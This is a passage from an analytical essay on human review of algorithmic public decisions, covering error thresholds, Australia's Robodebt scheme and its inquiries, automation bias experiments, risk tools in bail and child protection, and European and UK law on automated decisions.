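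The error count doesn't measure how serious each error is. Wrongly refusing a disabled person's care may do far more harm than paying for care that somebody doesn't strictly need. If so, the 32 corrections could prevent more harm than the 40 new mistakes cause.

Huq thinks the most relevant question about Catherine Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and that an error alone doesn't prove she was wronged. That may be reasonable when a prediction turns out to be wrong, since forecasts of uncertain events sometimes will be. It is less convincing when an agency has attached the wrong record to somebody, because a person could correct the mistake in minutes. Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue in *The Right to Contest AI* for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, in addition to regulation of whole systems. An agency would have good reason to want both, because complaints can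 reveal faults that its own tests missed.

### Choosing the outcome and the threshold

Another argument for human involvement is that designing an algorithm involves choices that distribute benefits and burdens among the public, so it matters who makes those choices and who has to defend them. The hospital algorithm's makers chose to predict cost when they could have predicted illness, and Dane County's bail tool needed a rule for turning risk scores into recommendations. This argument doesn't depend on errors in individual cases.

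Thresholds show this most clearly. Suppose that a benefits agency has a reliable estimate of the chance that a claimant owes it money. The agency considers a demand sent to someone who owes nothing to be k times as bad as a failure to pursue a real debt. To minimise the expected harm, it should send a demand only if:

chance of a debt > k ÷ (1 + k)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful demand is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. For 1,000 people who each have a 70% chance of owing money, the 50% threshold leads to about 300 wrongful demands, while the 80% threshold leads to none but leaves about 700 debts uncollected. Past records can help estimate the chance of a debt, but they can't determine k, which depends on how the public interest in recovering money compares with the harm of accusing innocent people.

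In *Power, Process, and Automated Decision-Making*, Waldman (2019) argues that engineers often make such choices when they turn a policy into code. They work for companies that value efficiency and present the results as neutral. He doubts that impact assessments and checklists will solve the problem, because a company can complete them without changing anything important. He wants the law to set substantive standards, with independent tests of whether a system meets them.

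This argument strongly supports democratic control over how a system is designed, but it gives much less support to human review of each case. A legislature or minister could choose the threshold k, publish it, defend it and let an algorithm apply it. If every reviewer used a private value of k instead, two people in the same position would get different results, and neither could vote against the person who chose it.

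Huq agrees that machines shouldn't make decisions with an ethical element, and he notes that public law seldom pursues a single goal. The exception for ethical decisions could cover many of the decisions in dispute. He also sees some value in leaving a law's aims partly open so that they can develop as officials and judges meet new cases, although other institutions could develop them instead.

### Being judged by fellow citizens

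John Tasioulas, introducing Sunstein's talk at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, asked whether an algorithm that reproduced just outcomes could do so by a just process. It would be unlikely to reason as a judge does, so it might offer the wrong kind of justification. He added that many people will find it dehumanising if machines rather than their fellow citizens make hard decisions about their most basic interests. He asked whether this would weaken the reciprocity and solidarity people hope for in a democracy.

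We can develop his point by considering what a judge and a defendant have in common. A judge who sends a woman to prison lives under the same laws and could one day be on trial too. The judge also has some idea of what it would mean to spend a year away from one's children. An algorithm shares none of this, however accurate it is. On this view, punishment is something citizens do to one another, and one of them must face the person being punished and take responsibility.

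Huq questions whether human decisions show more respect than automated ones. In a busy court or welfare office, a powerful stranger may examine a person's failings in public, judge the person in a few minutes and perhaps dislike them. A machine's impersonal treatment could be less humiliating, especially for people who feel ashamed of claiming benefits. He mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. He also suspects that the wish for a human decision-maker may be little more than an aesthetic preference, which the next generation may not share.

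Huq's examples are suggestive, as he says, and an app that people choose to use is not much like a court. The legal scholar T.R.S. Allan holds that the law's moral claim to obedience depends on citizens taking part as equals in decisions about them. Huq doesn't find that view of the state compelling, but he admits that he may have no complete answer to it.

The reciprocity argument is strongest when a decision expresses blame, as a criminal sentence does. It is weak when an office works out a tax refund, which many people would rather just receive quickly. It also requires the official to engage with the claimant, because an official who barely looks up from the screen offers very little solidarity. For routine benefits, an agency could let people choose between an automated decision and an interview.

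### The reviewer, the designer and the agency

Responsibility for an automated decision could fall on the person who reviews the case, the people who designed the system or the agency that uses it. The reviewer is the easiest to find and may have the least control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares a human operator in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator can absorb the blame for an accident they had limited power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology.

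Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off water to the steam generators, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then opened as designed but failed to close, which let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level in the core, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

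Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times reported on its front page that human error was mainly to blame. A presidential commission found deeper problems with the plant, but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from the designers of the control room and from managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe. She sees the same danger in self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver faced possible charges of vehicular manslaughter, although her job was to supervise a system that others had built.

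Elish's examples suggest that people should answer for what they could control. A referee in Nevada should answer for ignoring an obvious error on the page, but not for missing one that would have taken an hour to find. Designers should answer for faults they could have foreseen and for failing to be honest about a system's limits. The agency has the most control, because it chooses the system, decides how much time reviewers have and can stop using it. It should therefore answer for the whole arrangement, even if it has a good claim against a supplier.

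Holding an agency responsible can let the individuals in it avoid accountability. Many officials contribute to a large programme, and each can say that somebody else was in charge of the part that failed. The agency can also pay compensation out of public funds without any of them having to explain what they did. A senior official therefore has to answer for the system personally and be able to stop it.

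### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme tested these ideas on a large scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. A computer divided a person's annual earnings, taken from tax records, by 26, as though the person had earned the same amount every fortnight. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the government asked the person to prove that they had not under-reported their earnings. The government demanded repayment from anyone who failed to do so.

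Mia, an invented student, earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed no benefits. For the other 13 fortnights she had no work, truthfully reported no earnings and received benefits. Under a simplified benefit rule, she gets A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight. The computer spreads her annual earnings of A$26,000 evenly over the year, treating her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight.

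| Each fortnight on benefits | Using actual earnings | Using average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$450 |
| Debt for 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Mia owes nothing, but unless she can find her old payslips she receives a bill for A$5,850. The method could also miss real debts. If a man on benefits concealed A$2,000 he earned in one fortnight and did no other work that year, he would owe A$550 under the same rule. Averaged over the year, his earnings would be only about A$77 a fortnight, too low to reduce his benefit, so the computer would find no debt.

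Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report on the scheme for a public inquiry, explains on Austaxpolicy that averaging suits people with steady earnings all year, but many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours. Students were especially likely to be affected, because the Australian tax year doesn't match the academic year.

The calculation was consistent, so two people with the same records got the same debt. But it treated an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which broke the rules for working out income in Australia's Social Security Act. Because the calculation was consistent, it repeated this mistake for everyone in Mia's position. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

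An example from Huq helps explain why the average was such poor evidence. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, guesses that it is blue now, while a friend walks past and sees that it is. If the screen had been another colour, the friend would have noticed, but the owner would have made the same guess. The averaged figure resembles the owner's guess, because it would be A$1,000 whether Mia had earned nothing that fortnight or A$2,000. Huq thinks general patterns can be good enough for predictions, but finds it more troubling when officials rely on them to decide what somebody did in the past. This objection is to the evidence, not to the use of a computer, which could have applied the correct rule to Mia's payslips.

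### Who answered for Robodebt

Anyone could understand the scheme's calculation, which took an average by dividing by 26. Lawyers had advised in 2014 that using averages to calculate benefits might be inconsistent with the law. But the proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases, yet the government kept using it. This supports Huq's view that correcting single cases is a poor way to repair a system. But oversight of the whole system failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was lawful, but officials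 had withheld important information. The government stopped using the method only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of it were unlawful. The Federal Court ruled against the scheme later that year, and a settlement worth A$1.2 billion followed in 2020.

A new government then set up a public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) reports. The commission heard from 115 witnesses, including the mothers of people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Felten's tests could have exposed the faulty debts, but not what officials knew about the legal advice or why the Cabinet committee never saw it. The inquiry had to question people and read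 their messages to find that out.

The Royal Commission laid responsibility on people well above the staff who dealt with the public. It found that the omissions from the 2015 proposal were likely to mislead Cabinet, and that particular officials had knowingly misled the Ombudsman. It recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, that independent experts be able to examine the algorithms, and that a public body audit them. It also recommended changing the law so that agency heads could face disciplinary findings after they had left. According to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits, the government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

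In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission could consider only whether each person's conduct in certain events had been corrupt, not who was responsible for Robodebt. It found that four of the six had not acted corruptly, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had authorised work on the proposal in 2015, and Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme.

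The National Anti-Corruption Commission found serious corrupt conduct by the other two. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials in another department while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions from its investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its investigation therefore ended with two published findings, eleven years after the Cabinet committee approved the scheme.

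## What happens when people review algorithmic advice

The Robodebt inquiry recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review. Reviewers can correct mistakes but can also overturn correct decisions, so review improves accuracy only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

### When review reduces errors

In an invented example, an algorithm gets 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, and a person reviews every case, reversing 40% of the wrong results and 3% of the correct ones. That corrects 200 errors but creates 285 new ones, so the total rises from 500 to 585. The total rises even though the reviewer is about 13 times as likely to reverse a wrong result as a correct one, because there are 19 correct results for every wrong one.

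Let e be the share of the algorithm's results that are wrong, c the share of wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of correct results that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

c × e > s × (1 − e)

Here the left side is 0.02 and the right side is 0.0285. The same reviewer would be useful if the algorithm were less accurate:

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
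|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 210 | 2,010 |

This reviewer helps only when the algorithm's error rate is above about 7%. So when an agency improves its algorithm, reviewers who used to help may start to do harm, even though they are as careful as before.

As with exceptions for "broken legs", reversing yes-or-no results reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the reversals are right, and in the first row only 41% are. The review would still be worthwhile if the average error it corrected did more than about 1.4 times as much harm as the average error it created.

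An agency could also send the reviewer only the doubtful cases. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases contain 300 of the 500 errors, a reviewer who is just as good at judging these cases would correct 120 errors and create 21. The total would fall from 500 to 401.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Reviewers can trust an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough, so reviewers correct a smaller share of errors. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when the algorithm is still more accurate than the alternative. It leads reviewers to replace a larger share of correct results with wrong ones.

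*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides automation bias into errors of omission and commission. A pilot makes an error of omission by missing a fault because the cockpit computer gave no warning, and a doctor makes an error of commission by ordering an invasive test because the software wrongly recommended it.

Research has found that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, while having to answer to other people makes it less likely. Algorithm aversion grows when people see an algorithm repeat the same mistake, and shrinks when they have some control over its output. Researchers have found automation bias mainly in tasks where someone could in principle find out the right answer, such as diagnosing an illness. They have found aversion mainly in forecasts of how people will behave, where even the best possible algorithm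 will often be wrong.

The share of recommendations that reviewers accept does not show whether they rely on the advice too much or too little. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, a tool that prison officials in Catalonia use to assess the risk of reoffending. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues take this as a sign of excessive compliance, and they may be right, but the 3.2% covers prisoners at every level of risk, and officials may have had good reason to agree about most of them. To measure automation bias, researchers need cases where they know the advice is wrong.

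### Laboratory experiments

Experiments can use cases with known answers. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American teenagers had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each listing nine facts such as family background and favourite subject. Participants received a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that both sources were equally accurate on average. A computer randomly assigned 108 participants to a group that had to accept the prediction and the other 184 to a group that could change it. Participants earned a bonus for accurate predictions, but did not find out during the experiment how well they were doing.

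The participants who could change the predictions did so 63% of the time and made them slightly worse. Their final answers were off by 18.0 percentile points on average, compared with 17.4 for the participants who had to accept the predictions. They changed 60% of the predictions with the largest errors (at least 26 points) and 64% of the rest, and they made smaller changes to the ones with the largest errors. Even so, they were more confident in their answers than the other group.

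Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake". But the monitors in their experiment had little chance to succeed, because they saw only the facts that the model had used. The model made its largest errors on students who did much better or worse than similar students usually do, and the profiles may have contained no sign of this. The result is good evidence that review adds little when the reviewer has no information beyond what the algorithm used.

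Agudo and colleagues tested people with algorithmic errors that were easier to spot. In their first experiment, 150 people in Spain judged three criminal cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A supposed AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants gave their judgement before seeing the system's rating, and half gave it afterwards.

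| Share of participants who judged correctly | Before seeing the rating | After seeing the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cases in which the system was right | 35.1% | 63.2% |
| The case in which the system was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |

The rating improved people's judgements when it was right and made them worse when it was wrong. Having people judge before they saw the rating protected their first answer, but not their final one. After they saw the wrong rating and could correct it, only 43.2% gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of those who had seen the rating first. That difference could be due to chance.

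Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, so the wrong advice seems to have left more people undecided than convinced. Reviewers who compromise in this way have noticed a problem but haven't corrected it.

Agudo and colleagues describe one of several experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which people recruited online estimated the chance that a criminal defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial. Participants who made their own estimate first and then revised it after seeing the algorithm's were the most accurate. This is more encouraging than the Spanish result, so it is unclear how much an agency would gain by requiring reviewers to make their own estimate first.

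Green and Chen also found that participants were more willing to follow the algorithm when it rated a Black defendant as high-risk or a White defendant as low-risk. *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020) cites their finding that people helped by a risk tool were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants. A tool could therefore be equally accurate for both groups and still lead to unequal decisions.

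They also found, as Lee and colleagues summarise, that seeing a risk score can change how much weight people give to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who sees a score for the danger of releasing someone, but none for the harm of jailing them, might predict risk better but also become harsher than lawmakers intended.

Warnings about bias have had only a small effect so far. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to grant or refuse parole. Participants decided some cases alone, some with recommendations that the researchers had balanced to avoid favouring any group, and some with a chart as well, showing how ethnically biased the system might be. With the charts, their decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when they decided alone, but only marginally fairer than with the balanced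 recommendations but no chart.

Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the balanced advice, despite what the title suggests. The researchers also generated the bias levels in the charts at random, so the experiment could not show whether people can spot and correct a system that actually discriminates.

### Judges who see risk scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that risk assessment tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The effects were also modest at most in the Dane County trial of the Public Safety Assessment. Its researchers believed it was the first randomised trial in a real court of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

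Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. The judge saw the tool's scores and recommendation in 948 cases but not in the other 943, so comparing the two groups shows how much the advice changed the decisions.

| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail required, advice hidden | Cash bail required, advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Release on a signed promise | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
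| All cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when it was hidden from the judge and 75.5% when it was shown. Showing the recommendation changed who had to pay bail but hardly changed how many people did. It did not significantly change the number of mistakes, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge also did not become clearly better at recognising when to override the tool.

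In this county the tool alone made more mistakes than the judge, so there was little reason to expect that following it more closely would help. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that the best policy would be to show the advice only in a few extreme cases, when both ordinary risk scores were fairly high and the tool also warned of violence. This would reduce the error rate for new crimes by only about one percentage point. The data are interim and cover about 40% of the trial's cases. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*, their study of child protection, that an earlier analysis evaluated only one judge.

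Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened after Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing. According to a summary of their findings by Lee and colleagues, judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores. But judges were lenient towards young defendants even when their scores were high, and relied on the scores less over time. Public safety did not improve as hoped.

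These overrides may not have been mistakes, because the judges may have believed the scores but also seen youth as a reason for mercy. That would be another case of omitted payoffs.

Alex Albright found more worrying results in Kentucky, where a bail reform used risk scores to set a recommended default for each defendant. As Lee and colleagues describe the study, judges were more likely to override the default and impose harsher conditions on Black defendants than on comparable White defendants. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the racial gap also widened because judges in counties with a larger White population followed the recommendations more often.

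Differences between counties can produce a racial gap even if every judge treats both races alike. Suppose the tool recommends release for 1,000 White and 1,000 Black defendants. One county has 800 of the White defendants and 200 of the Black defendants, and its judges follow the recommendation 90% of the time. The other county has the remaining defendants, and its judges follow the recommendation 60% of the time. As a result, 84% of the White defendants are released but only 66% of the Black defendants. Training individual judges to ignore race would not close this gap, because it comes from the difference between the two counties.

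Reviewers may also correct mistakes in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland, where people sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more willing to follow ones that were mistakenly low. If errors in both directions were equally common, this pattern would turn noise into a bias towards leniency.

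An average across all judges can hide the few who override well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang compared bail judges' overrides with the recommendations they rejected, and found that only a minority of judges improved on the algorithm. Suppose that ten judges each override 100 yes-or-no recommendations. Nine of them are right 45 times and the tenth is right 70 times. Banning overrides would give each of the first nine judges 10 more correct decisions, but the tenth 40 fewer. It would be best to let only the tenth judge override, but a court would need long records to identify that judge, since some judges will do well for a while by luck. It would also have to explain why judges of the same rank had different powers.

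### Child protection workers

The most favourable evidence comes from child protection. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers answer calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate the family. Since August 2016, a tool has given most calls a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted chance of removal is high enough, the tool labels an investigation "mandatory", but a worker can still decline it if a supervisor agrees.

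In 2022 Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues reported that the tool alone would have investigated Black children more often than White children by a margin of 20 percentage points. The workers who used it had a gap of only 9 points. The county then supplied corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations and obtained these figures:

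| Share of children investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

Workers stopped the tool from widening the racial gap, but the bottom row shows that the gap in their own decisions was nearly the same as before. Following the simulated rule would have meant investigating more children of both races, which may explain part of its larger gap. The gap would also have been larger in relative terms, though, with Black children investigated 1.36 times as often as White children, compared with 1.16 times under the workers' decisions.

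A narrower gap does not show that workers chose the right families. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and workers using it for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show which is more accurate. An investigation can itself lead to a child's removal, so a decision to investigate may help cause the outcome that later counts as proof it was right. The workers were also trying to decide who needed a visit, not to predict removals.

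A software fault in the same county allowed a more direct test of review. The system miscalculated some of the inputs to its scores, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. Workers investigated 66% of the cases with the "mandatory" label, and 57% of those that had the label only because of the fault.

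Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they investigated, more than half of the underrated ones led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

These workers did use the tool. After it arrived, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved the "mandatory" label, up from 58%, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. But they also investigated most of the cases that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. De-Arteaga and colleagues assessed each displayed score by comparing it with the score the tool should have shown. Their study is good evidence that people can make up for a malfunction, but it doesn't show that they improve on a tool that works properly.

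Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial that measured what happened to the children. It covered 4,681 reported families in another American county, where teams of about five workers decide which reports to investigate. For randomly selected families, the team could consult a score estimating the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. Teams were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

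Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the teams had access to the score for their case, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The teams also did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so they were not following the scores mechanically. Notes from the meetings suggest that the tool saved workers from searching through a family's history and left them more time to consider recent changes. The benefits were mostly in the more complicated cases.

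The effect on fairness is less certain. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large when teams had the score, but the reductions were not statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. Unlike the fall in injuries, which comes directly from the trial, this estimate depends on modelling, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself.

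### What reviewers need

Reviewers seem to do better when they have relevant information the algorithm lacks. The child protection workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, but the students in Zurich had only the facts the model used. Lee and colleagues describe an advising programme at Georgia State University in which about two-thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly based on information from outside the algorithm. But extra information isn't always enough. The Dane County judge heard from lawyers and saw each defendant, and still made no fewer mistakes with the tool than without it.

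One possible reason is that the two tools saved different amounts of work. The Public Safety Assessment summarises a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, which a judge can read quickly. The child protection score summarised long records that a team had only minutes to discuss. A tool that saves reviewers a long search can give them more time to think, but they will lose that time if their agency uses it to increase caseloads.

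None of the field studies varied how much reviewers learned about their own results, so the case for feedback rests mostly on other evidence, such as the experiments in which lay people predicted reoffending better when they learned the outcome after each prediction. An agency could keep the kind of record that Dawes recommended and compare overrides with later outcomes, but it would still miss any unreported harm in families that nobody investigated.

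Reviewers also need the authority to disagree. In Allegheny County, they needed a supervisor's approval to reject a "mandatory" label, yet they rejected about a third of these labels. Requiring approval makes careless overrides harder, but it can also discourage justified ones, as can the Nevada plan to investigate every disagreement.

Reviewers' skill may be harder to maintain than their authority. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the Allegheny workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. People who start work after a tool arrives may never get that practice, so the successful reviews of 2016 and 2017 do not guarantee that the county's newer workers will do as well. An agency could preserve the skill by having staff decide some cases without the score, which would also show how well they do on their own.

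Explaining algorithmic advice may not help people review it. The Allegheny workers saw only a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that showing the facts behind it might have helped workers find the fault, or might have stopped them from checking the original records. Daish and colleagues cite experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice without making them more accurate.

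These conclusions come from comparing studies that differ in many ways. A trial that gave some reviewers twice as much time as others, or told only some of them how their cases ended, would provide much stronger evidence.

### Whether overrides bring noise back

Overrides can bring back noise that an algorithm removed, just as exceptions to an admissions formula can. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish relevant information that isn't in the records, such as a defendant's remorse, from noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. Only overrides based on the relevant information are likely to improve decisions.

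How much noise returns depends on how often reviewers override the algorithm and whether they override the same cases. Suppose any two reviewers would each override 10% of yes-or-no recommendations. If both respond to the same facts and override the same cases, they never disagree. If their choices are unrelated, they reach different results in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of cases. An agency that looked only at the override rate could not tell these situations apart.

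There is evidence of level noise in overrides. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, researchers agree that risk tools have had disappointing effects on jailing largely because judges vary widely in how closely they follow the tools. A defendant's chance of release then depends partly on whether the judge trusts the tool. Reviewers can also limit the effect of noise from the algorithm. The admissions officers' decisions, for example, hardly changed with the choice of model.

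Advice can still make people more consistent than they would be without it, even if they don't follow it completely. Suppose that judges acting alone have no bias, but their sentences have noise of 2 years. An algorithm has no noise, but its sentences are 1 year too long. Each judge gives the algorithm's figure a weight of w and their own figure a weight of 1 − w. If all judges use the same weight:

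mean squared error = w² × 1² + (1 − w)² × 2²

| Weight on the algorithm | Bias (years) | Noise (years) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (judges alone) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 1 (algorithm alone) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best weight here is 0.8, which gives a smaller error than either the judges or the algorithm alone. The judges' views offset part of the algorithm's bias, and the algorithm removes most of the judges' noise. This result depends on every judge using the same weight. If some judges follow the algorithm closely and others hardly at all, part of the noise comes back. That is a reason for a court to build the judge's view into the formula with a fixed weight, as Yu and Kuncel suggest for hiring.

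Counting overrides may also miss some of the discretion people use. Lee and colleagues cite research by Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin in a police department and a criminal court, where new algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. For example, an official who cannot easily reject a score might change how they fill in the form that produces it. The records would then show few overrides, although two officials could still give the same person different results.

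An agency could check for this with a noise audit. It would give several reviewers the same files, show the algorithm's advice to a random half of them, and compare how much the reviewers in each half disagree with one another. If each reviewer also filled in the form from the original documents, the audit would include differences in the facts they recorded. By putting some known errors in the advice, the agency could see whether reviewers had become more consistent because they made better decisions or because they accepted the same mistakes.

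## How laws and institutions organise human review

Most laws on automated decisions require a person to take part, but few require evidence that human involvement improves the decisions. The laws differ mainly in how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as automated, and in what those affected can demand after an unfavourable result.

### Article 22 and two European judgments

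Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit would normally have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

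The word "solely" leaves a loophole, because an organisation could have a clerk approve every refusal the computer proposes and then claim that a person had decided. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) quotes guidance from European regulators that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The legal article itself doesn't include this standard.

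Another gap appears when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have had no useful remedy, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

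The same reasoning could apply to a council that buys fraud scores and nearly always follows them. But the court did not say how often a user must follow a score before that counts as drawing strongly on it. A high rate of agreement also doesn't by itself show that the user has stopped checking.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, concerned what people can learn about such a score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data the check had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might help. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information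 to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer can see. Such explanations make human review more useful, because people can correct a false record only if they know it affected them.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many tools for hiring, public benefits and criminal justice. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. This awareness may achieve little. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people had received training and explicit instructions to check the system.

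Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output seriously affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the system's help, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee approve the system's output.

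The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, therefore, an agency's benefits tool doesn't yet have to meet Article 14, but Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to the agency's decisions.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

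The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it with section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system with safeguards.

Organisations can now take many significant decisions without human involvement, though tighter limits apply if they use "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity. People can ask for human intervention only after a solely automated decision has been made, and the organisation must then provide it. It must also tell them about the decision and let them make representations and contest the result. Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected before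 the bill passed that people would lose the right not to have computers make such decisions unless special category data were involved.

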